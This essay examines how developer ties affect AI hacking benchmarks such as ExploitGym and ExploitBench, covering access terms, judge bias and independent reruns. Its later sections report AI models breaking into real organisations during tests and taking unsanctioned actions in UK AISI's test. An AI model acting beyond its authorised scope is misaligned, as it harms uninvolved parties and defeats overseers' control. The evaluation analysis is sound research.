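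But the possible biases add up. If the judge's error rate were at the top of its range, only 136 successes would be genuine, and the file would need to account for just 16 of them to erase the lead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single set of instructions may favour one model and that tailored instructions may raise scores, so it is odd that they didn't measure the effect of the one tailored set they used.

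Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.1, had no employee among the authors. Its model ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software, although Wang and colleagues describe each pairing as the one the model's developer recommends. GLM-5.1 used almost the full two hours on the average task and refused to continue in 23 cases. Someone from Z.ai might have suggested ways to avoid both problems. Better settings would probably have raised its 4 successes by an unknown amount, but they seem very unlikely to have brought it near the top two.

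### Six-hour runs for two Claude models

To find out whether two hours was too short, Wang and colleagues also gave two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, up to six hours per task. They explain that cost prevented them from including more models. Mythos Preview went from 127 successes after two hours to 204 after six and was still improving, while Opus 4.6 went from 15 to 16.

Mythos Preview was also tested with extra time, while GPT-5.5 was not. This does not affect the two-hour scores. GPT-5.5 might also have benefited from more time, since it ran out on 36% of tasks, compared with 24% for Mythos Preview, but how much it would have gained is unknown.

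Cost is a plausible reason for leaving GPT-5.5 out of the six-hour runs. At the paper's estimate of $34.55 per task, its two-hour run cost about $31,000, and a six-hour run could have cost up to three times as much. A developer can run its own model far more cheaply than a university can, so its model can end up with the fuller analysis even if nobody intends to favour it.

In this experiment, extra time helped one of the strongest models a great deal but barely helped one much weaker model from the same company. *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, the centre that led the project, summarised the experiment as "More time, more exploits, but only at the frontier", which is a broader claim than the evidence supports.

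The six-hour experiment also casts some doubt on the main result. Mythos Preview had 127 successes at the two-hour mark, compared with 157 in the ordinary two-hour experiment. The newsletter gives both figures, but neither it nor the paper explains the difference.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. Chance affects the total most when the model is equally likely to succeed on every task, and even then two identical runs would differ by 30 or more only about one time in twenty, assuming the tasks are independent. The model may have paced itself differently if it knew it had six hours. Slower servers or a changed setting could also be responsible.

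Whatever the cause, the difference is nearly as large as Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. With 127 successes, Mythos Preview would have been only 7 ahead. Each score in the main table also comes from a single attempt per task, so readers can't see how much the results would vary between runs. The safest conclusion is that both models could exploit more than 100 of these flaws and that Mythos Preview was probably somewhat better at exploiting the intended ones, though the exact size of its lead is much less certain.

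### Inputs made by Claude and flaws found by Google

Claude also helped build some of the tasks. Most of the everyday-software tasks came from CyberGym, which already had an input to trigger each flaw. Wang and colleagues added flaws that people had found by other means, such as reading the code, and these had no triggering inputs. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the missing inputs, then checked each by hand and kept only those that worked.

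This could have favoured Claude models in two ways. A flaw that Opus 4.6 couldn't trigger never became a task, so the selection may have included more of the flaws that Claude models understand. Claude models may also find it easier to build on an input that another Claude model wrote. All these tasks are in everyday software, where Mythos Preview gained nearly all of its lead. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of these tasks or how each model did on them, so readers can't calculate the effect.

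Some indirect evidence suggests that any advantage from model-written inputs was small. Opus 4.6 should have gained as much as any model from inputs it had written itself, yet it solved only 12 tasks in everyday software, compared with 10 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38 for GPT-5.4. The hand checks also make it unlikely that many of the inputs were faulty. Publishing separate scores for the two sources of inputs could settle most of the question.

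The kernel tasks raise a similar but smaller issue. Some of them come from a Google programme in which researchers submit working exploits. Wang and colleagues had people work with an AI agent to cut each exploit down to an input that only triggers the flaw. They don't name the agent, so readers can't tell which developer's models, if any, this might have helped.

Google has much broader influence on the tasks because its bug-finding programmes supplied many of the flaws and V8 is its product. Google could have an interest in making Gemini look capable or its browser look secure.

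The results show no sign of either interest. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 12 tasks, and models still succeeded on 20 V8 tasks with the defences on. The flaws also came from public records that other researchers can inspect. Google keeps the original test cases from one of its V8 bug-finding services private, so Wang and colleagues recovered inputs from the public tests that accompanied each repair. The project evidently didn't have free use of Google's private files, even with three Google co-authors.

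Google's programmes affected the general level of the scores. Automated tools find many crashes that are shallow or hard to exploit, and models did better on V8 flaws that people had reported than on those that Google's service had found. Because so much of the benchmark came from automated bug-finding, every model probably looks weaker on it than it would on flaws that human experts had picked out as serious. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. At least one model succeeded on 239 of them, counting the longer runs, but nobody knows how many are exploitable, so a reader can't put an upper limit on this effect.

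The academics' earlier work shaped the benchmark too. CyberGym came from Berkeley, and some of the V8 flaws came from a study co-written by Thorsten Holz, scientific director of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, who also co-wrote ExploitGym. The academics had professional reasons to want both projects to look useful, but that gave them no obvious reason to favour one developer's model.

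### What the companies made possible

The academics needed Anthropic's agreement to test Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's to test GPT-5.5 with its safety filters off. Without those two companies, the highest score would have been 54 at best, because GPT-5.4, which scored 54, also ran under a scheme that switches off safeguards for approved researchers. Readers would have thought that AI agents could exploit about 6% of these flaws, when the strongest could exploit about 17%. For someone deciding how urgently to defend their software, that error would be far worse than counting the 5 or even 21 extra successes that a lenient judge might have added.

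This is a strong argument for cooperating with developers, but a weaker one for making their employees co-authors. Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench results for Mythos Preview without any Anthropic co-authors, although Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran the model for that benchmark too. Still, co-authorship shows the companies' involvement on the first page. A developer that gives advice and runs experiments without being listed as an author may have just as much influence.

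At least one of the senior academics felt able to speak critically of a partner. When the Max Planck Society asked Holz in May whether Anthropic's warning about Mythos was a publicity stunt or a real danger, he answered "Probably both" and added that corporate communication always has a strategic side. But Berkeley RDI was glad to announce that Anthropic had used ExploitGym in evaluating the model. A benchmark gains prestige when a leading developer adopts it, so the academics stood to gain from Anthropic's goodwill even though they controlled the design.

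Wang and colleagues also disclosed most of the differences in treatment themselves. They reported the single judge, its two mistakes, the extra instructions, the choice of models for the longer runs and the use of Claude to write inputs. Without those details, nobody outside the project could have estimated the judge's effect. They could fill several of the remaining gaps without new experiments by publishing the instruction file, explaining the 127 successes and separating the scores for tasks with Claude-made inputs. Measuring the instruction file's effect would take new runs of Mythos Preview, for which they would again need Anthropic.

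## What evaluators need from the company they are testing

Neither ExploitGym nor ExploitBench could have included Mythos Preview without Anthropic's permission. Evaluators can work without a developer's staff or even its money, but they need its permission to test a model it hasn't released.

### What the developer decides

The developer first decides who may test the model. Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026 and confined testing to Project Glasswing, a programme involving around 50 major organisations, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

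The developer also decides when testing begins and how long it lasts. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its typical job involves thousands of simulated attacks and takes 48 to 72 hours. In three days a team can run an existing test many times, but it has little chance to notice that a model keeps failing for a trivial reason, fix the problem and start again.

Evaluators also need to know which safeguards are active on the model they are testing. Classifiers are separate programs that monitor a model's work and block what looks dangerous, while safety training teaches the model itself to refuse. For the tests described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic removed the classifiers but kept the safety training. It sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which have neither. Two evaluators could therefore both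 truthfully report that they tested a model with safeguards off, even if only one of the models had safety training.

Computing power matters more as the tests get longer. METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack, more than six times the estimated cost of testing Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI also let METR send requests to its models at an unusually high rate. Without that, METR could hardly have analysed over a thousand very long records in the time it had.

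Finally, the developer may have a say in what evaluators publish. Anthropic at first required Glasswing participants to keep their discoveries confidential. Quartz (2026) reported that it relented in May after critics objected that smaller organisations would remain exposed to attack, and that participants may now share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public. In a statement to Reuters, quoted by the blog Virtual Uncle, Anthropic said the participants themselves had asked for confidentiality. The rule concerned software flaws rather than benchmark scores, and there are good reasons not to publish a flaw before it is fixed. But it shows that a developer can set disclosure rules as a condition of access and change them later.

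Some of these decisions only limit what evaluators can test, as when a developer withholds its best model but lets outsiders test its public ones. Others change the test results. Suppose a model could solve 20% of a benchmark's tasks, but a leftover filter blocks 15% of its attempts at random. The model will score 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%. Evaluators can recover the true figure by dividing 17% by 0.85, but only if they know how many attempts the filter blocked. Otherwise they will publish a number that is too low. In practice, a filter would probably block the attempts that look most dangerous, which are also the most likely to succeed, so even the corrected figure would be too low.

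A developer can bias an evaluation by limiting access with the result in mind, for instance by inviting outsiders to test only the models it expects to look safe. Evaluators can't correct for this because they don't know which models the developer chose not to invite them to test.

### Trusted-access programmes

A trusted-access programme gives approved security professionals a model with some of its cyber safeguards relaxed. ExploitGym used one for GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since made its Trusted Access for Cyber part of a product line called Daybreak, with levels named Blue and Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level until October 2026 and now has three.

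| Level | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults applying for themselves, organisations, governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models, but usually not on GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and its successors too, and access to a specialised cyber model |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, including confirming that a vulnerability is real |
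| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, normally up to 75 users | Writing exploits and carrying out authorised attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, normally up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, after a review involving the US government |

Both companies designed these programmes for people who defend or test real systems, and benchmark authors don't fit them well. A benchmark like ExploitGym requires exploits, and so requires Red Team Access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Universities may apply, but Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from in-house attack teams, security firms and government teams, none of which describes a few academics and their doctoral students. A researcher applying alone can't get Red Team Access. OpenAI's current rules also exclude lone researchers from Daybreak Red, so they would normally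 have to test OpenAI's strongest models with the standard safeguards on.

Neither company's description of its programme restricts the publication of results, although applicants must also accept separate terms. This is an advantage over the original Glasswing arrangement. Both companies keep considerable discretion over access. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a very broad criterion. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Nothing suggests that either company would use these powers against a team with an unwelcome result, but a team that needs the same models for future papers might not want to risk losing access.

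The programmes can also affect the scores. Both companies warn that some refusals remain after approval. OpenAI's relaxed setting is off by default even for approved users, so a team that forgets to enable it could end up testing the model with its ordinary safeguards on. Evaluators who use these programmes should therefore report their level of access and count the refusals.

Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. This is sensible, but it puts a team's unpublished tasks on the servers of the company whose models the team is testing.

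### Institutes, contractors and non-profits

These programmes cover models that the companies already offer to customers. Evaluators who want to test a model before release need a separate arrangement, and their bargaining position depends on what kind of organisation they are.

Government institutes can publish under their own name. US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) did so in a joint report that covered biology as well as hacking, on an upgraded Claude Sonnet model. Institutes can also test under very permissive conditions. In July 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off, and with live internet access because real attackers have it.

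Even so, an institute has to ask the company for the test conditions it needs. After that test went wrong, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its arrangements with outside testers, including how it agrees on the scope of a test and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. OpenAI evidently regards these decisions as its own, even when the tester is a government.

Contractors get regular access because developers are their customers. Irregular, which supplied Google DeepMind's private tasks when it was called Pattern Labs, has since tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Frenkel's New York Times article *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, it has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million from venture capital firms. That money makes the company less dependent on any one fee, but its investors presumably expect it to grow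 by selling more tests to much the same few developers. A contractor also has to consider its customers when it publishes. When Irregular's tests went wrong, it waited to publish its account until the customers involved had made their statements, and described the delay as respect for their processes.

METR doesn't take payment from developers for its assessments. Donations fund it, and it refuses any that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Losing this free use wouldn't reduce METR's income, but METR would have to find another way to do the work it uses the models for, or do less.

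METR also has to keep developers' plans secret. Under the confidentiality policy that METR (2026) describes, only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename. As a result, outsiders can't tell how many tests METR has under way or whether any ended without a public report.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face attack, gives the clearest account of the terms evaluators work under. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR could describe the general terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other information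 that wasn't already public. METR's private report had over 100 word-for-word extracts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR made corrections and changed some of the emphasis and tone.

To protect itself, METR states on the first page of its report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR's investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge with unusual candour that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, but this is a direct admission that an evaluator with no financial tie to a developer can soften its work to preserve access. METR's findings of fact are probably more trustworthy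 than its tone, since the report praises OpenAI's openness a good deal.

The investigation was still worthwhile. OpenAI extended METR's visit from two days to six after METR pointed out gaps in the data. METR also learned about OpenAI's use of ExploitGym, which OpenAI had been running when the attack happened. As METR understood it, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check on whether a model used the intended flaw, so scores from those runs would have counted every captured flag. An outsider who saw only a final score couldn't have known this.

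A developer can gain some credibility from an independent investigation for statements that the investigators never examined. OpenAI (2026) had announced that METR's outside assessment would inform its own technical report. But METR didn't see OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) before it came out, and checking the claims in it was outside the agreed scope.

### Tests that reached real companies

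In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during tests with Irregular. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets on isolated machines, but the machines had internet access. In one scenario, the fictional company also had the same name as a real website. Frenkel also links the Hugging Face attack to Irregular's tests, but OpenAI treats it as a separate incident that happened during OpenAI's internal evaluations.

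Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. Six is too few to have much effect on any score. But the earliest happened in April, and nobody noticed until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to look.

The companies described their responsibility differently. Meta said that Irregular had incorrectly allowed Meta's model to access the internet (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI referred to a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular attributed the clash of names to "human oversight".

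Anthropic's version best fits how the work was divided. Irregular built the environment and chose the name. Anthropic wrote the instructions telling the model that it had no internet access and ran the model without its usual safeguards. Either company could have checked the connection or read the records sooner, as Anthropic concedes. Each apparently assumed that the model had no internet access, as the instructions said. A contractor that leaves a connection open has made a basic mistake, but the developer knows best what its model might do with one, so the developer has a duty to check the connection itself.

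Anthropic writes that outside partners provide "independent, third-party assessments" of its models, but Anthropic wrote the instructions for these tests and Irregular supplied the environment, so they were joint tests. If Anthropic shares responsibility when such a test fails, it can't reasonably present a successful one as an outside partner's assessment alone.

Because three competing developers shared one contractor, a single faulty environment affected them all. Sharing a contractor also meant that one developer's discovery could help the others. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It also plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with the customer beforehand. This would have been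 an obvious precaution from the start, and readers would learn more from published results if the developers released those documents with them.

UK AISI's test failed even though no contractor was involved. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access but hadn't told them how they could and couldn't use it. It identified 19 unsanctioned events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in the test. Independence from developers evidently doesn't make an evaluator careful. But the institute noticed the problem within three days of starting, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had taken about three months.

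The public institute was also more forthcoming than Irregular. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the institute named the models, said how many events there were and when it detected them, and promised an independent review. Irregular never gave a total number of events, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The article is wrong on one point, because Irregular's post does say whether it had notified the victims. The difference in openness is to be expected, since a public institute answers to its government and a contractor's customers may not want the details published.

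The legal position is unsettled. The organisations that the models broke into had not agreed to take part in a test, and The Record notes possible questions under computer-misuse and data-protection law. If a court has to divide the blame, a written agreement about who controlled the internet connection will matter much more than a blog post.

When a test goes wrong, it can also harm people who wrote it but are not running it. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an OpenAI agent in the Hugging Face attack reached infrastructure connected to CyberGym, the Berkeley project from which ExploitGym grew. OpenAI was running the benchmark alone at the time.

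### Refusing the developer's terms

A team that dislikes these terms can refuse them. It can instead buy ordinary access to public models, or download models released for anyone to run, and publish whatever it finds without anyone redacting it. But it will be testing weaker models, or strong ones with their safeguards on. If every careful team refused, only less careful teams would be left to test the models that governments worry about most.

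Teams can partly avoid this choice by doing both. METR has worked inside the companies and has also evaluated some models after release without involving their developers. If its independent results closely match those it obtained on a developer's terms, readers have some reason to trust the restricted work. This comparison doesn't cover models that are never released.

Outsiders would also benefit from a legal safe harbour, a promise from a company or in law that researchers who test a product in good faith and report flaws responsibly won't be sued or lose their accounts. It would have helped the New York University team that Facebook threatened. If it covered trusted access, it would also make it easier for a team with that access to publish a harsh result. But a safe harbour only protects people who can already test a model. It wouldn't oblige a developer to provide an unreleased model,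 switch off a filter or pay for the runs.

Access by right would go further, by letting qualified evaluators in even if the developer didn't want them there. Crash investigators don't need an airline's invitation, and evaluators with the same standing wouldn't have to worry about being invited back, a pressure METR admitted to. US law is far from granting such a right. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't even cover events like the recent ones at OpenAI. He wants lawmakers to expand them because companies can abandon voluntary schemes for disclosing incidents.

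A right of access creates a security risk, because every new evaluator with an unfiltered model is another place from which the model could cause damage. UK AISI's experience shows that even a well-funded government body can lose control of a test. This risk is a good reason to make evaluators prove that they can contain a model, but a weaker reason to let the developer decide which evaluators have done so, because the developer has an interest in the decision.

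So far, developers have given evaluators access only by invitation. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review unpublished evidence for a report on the risks of AI agents inside those companies. Each company could approve which of its unpublished evidence METR disclosed. OpenAI then let METR into its offices in the summer. Anthropic said on 30 July that it was discussing having METR review its incidents, with access to all the transcripts, and it was still planning the review at the end of August.

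METR's terms at OpenAI fell short of the embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues propose, because OpenAI could redact any non-public information, even if it wasn't sensitive.

METR has called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, The Decoder reported. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, compared with the six days it had at OpenAI.

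## Whether other teams get the same result

The best reason to believe a result is that another team, with different ties, got it too. A statement that a company had no influence removes one reason for doubt, but readers usually have to take it on trust, whereas repeating the evaluation tests the result itself. If a company's involvement raised the first score, a team with no ties to the company should get a lower one, even if the first team believed it was free of influence.

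### What each kind of repeat can catch

The most direct check is for a second team to run the same benchmark. This can expose lucky runs, favourable settings and misreported numbers. But any fault in the tasks or the grader affects the second team's results too, so both teams may get the same wrong answer.

Another option is to build a different test of the same ability. If two tests with different tasks and graders rank the models the same way, that ranking is less likely to be the result of a fault in either test. If the rankings disagree, it can be very hard to work out why, because the tests differ in so many ways.

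Regrading stored records is the easiest check because nobody has to run the model again. It can catch a lenient grader but not a bad setting or a discarded attempt.

In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) checked the tasks and grading of CyberGym, the Berkeley benchmark that supplied most of ExploitGym's everyday-software tasks. CyberGym counts an attempt as successful if the model's input crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22%). In 110 of these, the description and the patch pointed to a different flaw from the one in the original crash report. They also examined the final inputs from a complete run of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to see whether each triggered the intended flaw, but they caution that those verdicts need independent validation.

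Their audit covered CyberGym rather than ExploitGym, but ExploitGym may have inherited some of the problem. ExploitGym's judge has to decide whether a model used the intended flaw, which is difficult if the task description describes a different one. At CyberGym's rate of 110 in 1,507, up to about 38 of ExploitGym's 520 everyday-software tasks would have this defect. The true number may be lower, because Wang and colleagues rebuilt and filtered the tasks. The defect would affect every model, so it would cast more doubt on the scores than on the ranking.

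A repeated evaluation is much weaker evidence if both teams could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of ranking two models incorrectly. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. But if half of each team's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a specially configured model that the developer supplied to both, the chance that both are wrong is about 5%. Adding the second team then halves the risk instead of cutting it to a tenth.

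### How ExploitBench grades an exploit

ExploitBench tests the same ability as ExploitGym in a different way. Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 steps, grouped into five tiers. At the lowest tier, the model only has to make V8 execute the faulty code. At the second, it must trigger the flaw, for instance by crashing the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. At the third, it gains some control over memory inside the V8 sandbox, a barrier meant to stop a corrupted web script from affecting the rest of the program. At the fourth, it gets past that barrier, and at the fifth, it takes control of the program and runs its own code.

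At the top step, a program grades the exploit without an AI judge. The grader generates a random name, and the exploit must change the name of V8's main thread to match it. Ordinary JavaScript can't do this, so a match means the attacker's own code has run. The grader repeats its checks three times with memory arranged differently and gives credit only if the exploit works every time. Models submitted 429 attempts containing fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit from them.

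These graders don't need to identify which flaw a model was targeting, and they always give the same submission the same result. But they are specific to V8, and an exploit that works in two rounds out of three gets no credit. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that ExploitGym's flag is the better measure of how many flaws lead to any code execution.

They also made the test easy to repeat by publishing the code and software environments and fixing every software package at its version on a given date. Besides the main results, they published results from coached runs, in which the software prompted models to submit work or continue, and from the GPT-5.5 runs in Codex CLI.

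### Who ran the Claude models

Lee and Brumley state that Anthropic gave credits but had no part in the measurements or their interpretation. This conflicts with the account by Cheng and colleagues, who write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models.

The benchmark's website and the paper almost certainly used the same coached runs, so a difference in runs probably doesn't explain the conflict between the two accounts. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported that 122 Mythos Preview runs on the website had cost about $36,428. The average coached run in the paper cost $298.59, and 122 runs at that average also come to $36,428.

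A footnote in the paper also fits Anthropic's account. The four Claude models had five attempts per flaw, while every other model had three, which suggests that the Claude models were run separately. Lee and Brumley used only the first three attempts in the main results, so the extra ones gave Claude no advantage. But Anthropic probably ran its own models, and if so, the paper's statement is wrong on an important point.

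It is less clear how thoroughly Lee and Brumley verified those runs. They report an automatic check for cheating on 615 runs from the main experiment, but nine models with three attempts at each of 41 flaws would produce 1,107. Five models would produce exactly 615, and five of the nine came from companies other than Anthropic, so the check may have left out Claude altogether, though the paper doesn't identify the runs. However, The Decoder reports that Lee, who has found more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, read the Mythos Preview transcripts one by one. This is a much better safeguard than an automatic scan, but readers have to rely on his judgement.

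Outsiders can't repeat that review. Lee and Brumley published transcripts only for the public models, so anyone can re-grade the attempts that failed to reach code execution but not the 18 successes that made the headlines. There may be a good reason to withhold the other transcripts, which would show in detail how a restricted model builds exploits. But Lee and Brumley could have allowed an independent check by giving a random sample to a few outside experts.

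The funding statement also omits Bugcrowd's business in training environments. In his post for Bugcrowd, Brumley writes that the company already does this work with some of the leading AI labs, but he doesn't name them, so they may or may not include Anthropic or OpenAI. The paper mentions credits only from Anthropic, but according to The Decoder, OpenAI provided them too. If so, financial support for the two leading models was more similar than the paper suggests.

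### The same two models on V8

V8 is the only software that appears in both benchmarks, and only Wang and colleagues also tested it with defences off.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, defences off, 185 flaws | 38 (21%) | 27 (15%) |
| ExploitGym, defences on | 17 (9%) | 3 (2%) |
| ExploitBench, some control inside the sandbox, 41 flaws | 35 (85%) | 13 (32%), or 20 (49%) in Codex CLI |
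| ExploitBench, code execution | 18 (44%) | 0, or 1 (2%) in Codex CLI |

Mythos Preview is ahead in every row. Its lead in the first row is modest, and if the two models had solved entirely different flaws, luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The 17-to-3 split with defences on is much harder to attribute to luck, because equally capable models would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in 300.

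The agreement also weakens some of the doubts about ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview had extra instructions and a Claude-only judge. ExploitBench used a common prompt and no AI judge, so those differences can't explain why Mythos Preview also came first there. Mythos Preview was therefore very likely better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting V8 with its defences on.

This conclusion doesn't extend to all software. GPT-5.5 stayed ahead by 8 to 3 on ExploitGym's Linux kernel tasks with defences on, and ExploitBench has no kernel tasks for comparison.

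The lead varies so much mainly because of the sandbox. When the sandbox is off, a model that can corrupt memory inside V8 has already done much of the hard work, so the closest equivalent in ExploitBench is the third tier rather than code execution. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 35 to 20 on that tier if GPT-5.5 uses Codex CLI, as it did in ExploitGym. That ratio of 1.75 is not far from ExploitGym's 1.4 with defences off. When a model has to get past the sandbox, the ratio rises to almost 6 in ExploitGym and 18 in ExploitBench.

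ExploitBench's third tier is only roughly comparable to success on ExploitGym, because it stops short of a finished exploit. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that tier on 16 of 41 flaws, more than GPT-5.5 did in the main ExploitBench runs, but it exploited only 2 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws. The same model ranked first on both benchmarks, but the order of the others differed.

ExploitBench's percentages are also higher because of its choice of flaws, the patch it gives the model and its pooling of three attempts. On a typical flaw that Mythos Preview exploited, two of the three attempts succeeded, so a single attempt would have yielded roughly 12 exploits instead of 18. ExploitGym's totals with defences on are probably too low, because Wang and colleagues re-ran only the tasks that each model had already solved, so a task counted only if the model solved it both times.

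Despite these differences, the two benchmarks aren't fully independent checks on Mythos Preview. For both, Anthropic controlled access to the model and, by its own account, ran it. If Anthropic had used an unusually strong version or configuration, both scores would be too high, and having different graders wouldn't reveal this. Anthropic also chose which tests to cooperate with, and readers don't know whether it declined others.

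The UK's AI Security Institute provides some further support. The Decoder reports that the institute also found Mythos Preview somewhat better than GPT-5.5, though Mythos Preview cost much more. The institute needed Anthropic's permission too, but it has no obvious reason to prefer one American company's model to another's.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* provides weaker confirmation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concludes that Mythos Preview is much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, and that older benchmarks hid the gap because both models scored close to the maximum. This plausibly explains why the models looked closer in early comparisons. But Epoch AI credits ExploitBench and ExploitGym with revealing the gap in its index of cyber ability, so treating the index as a third piece of evidence would count the same results twice.

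### Eighteen exploits or twenty-one

Some reports credit Mythos Preview with 21 exploits on ExploitBench instead of 18. Cheng and colleagues explain that the higher number combines two sets of runs. Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws in the main runs and 16 in the coached runs, so a combined total of 21 means it exploited 13 in both sets, 5 only without coaching and 3 only with it.

Both figures are correct, but the model had three attempts at each flaw for the first and six for the second. The Decoder wrongly attributed all 21 to runs with "occasional human hints". Software sent the hints, and the coached runs produced only 16. A reader could easily have concluded that coaching made the model better at the hardest step, but the model finished fewer exploits with coaching than without.

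GPT-5.5 has a total of two exploits on the website but one in the paper. The website's total may come from a later set of runs, since The Decoder's figures imply that each run cost $25 instead of $10.

Brumley's post also gives two, but it makes the more serious claim that GPT-5.5 got past the V8 sandbox about half the time. According to his own paper, it did so on at most 2 of 41 flaws in any set of runs. The "half" seems to refer to control inside the sandbox, which GPT-5.5 achieved on 20 flaws with Codex CLI and 22 with coaching. Someone who read only the post would wrongly think that a public model could routinely break one of Chrome's main defences.

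### Reruns by governments and other researchers

In July 2026, two government institutes ran ExploitBench themselves to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 didn't reach code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models scored 76.2% overall, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. These percentages evidently include credit for partial progress, since 20 out of 41 is 49%.

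The institutes' test shows that models can reach the top tier on almost half the flaws when neither Anthropic nor the benchmark's authors are in charge, which makes the original result of 18 much easier to believe. It isn't an exact repeat of the May experiment, because the institutes don't name the leading models in their text and some may be newer than Mythos Preview.

The institutes have their own interests, since an American agency was comparing a Chinese model with American ones. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which could have made the comparison unfair if Kimi K3 had kept refusing, but they report that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the work. A second test, a simulated attack on a company network, supported the same conclusion. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

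Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 for public download by 27 July. Outsiders could then repeat the government's test without asking the developer, which they cannot do for Mythos Preview.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, built a separate test called KEX-bench. They are from the University of Illinois, South Korea's defence ministry and independent research, and none lists an AI company as an affiliation. They didn't re-run ExploitGym, and their main results don't include Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, so the study can't show which of those two is better on kernels. It ranks two other models from ExploitGym in a different order than ExploitGym did.

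In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 solved far more tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, though each solved just one kernel task. On KEX-bench, when the models were given an input that triggers the flaw, Opus 4.6 solved 31 of 45 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 19. KEX-bench also gives the model the patch and asks for one building block of an exploit, such as control over a particular piece of memory, while ExploitGym requires a complete attack. Opus 4.6 may be good at producing the parts but poor at assembling them. Because the two rankings differ, it is risky to call one model "better at exploitation" based on a single benchmark.

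KEX-bench also shows how much scores vary when the testers have no reason to favour a model. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on the 25 Linux tasks, and its total ranged from 8 to 13. They also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two agent programs with the same prompt, tools and budget. It solved 19 Linux tasks in Claude Code but only 10 in OpenCode. A second team could therefore get about half the original score without either team making a mistake, so failing to reproduce a score is weak evidence of bias unless both teams used the same agent software.

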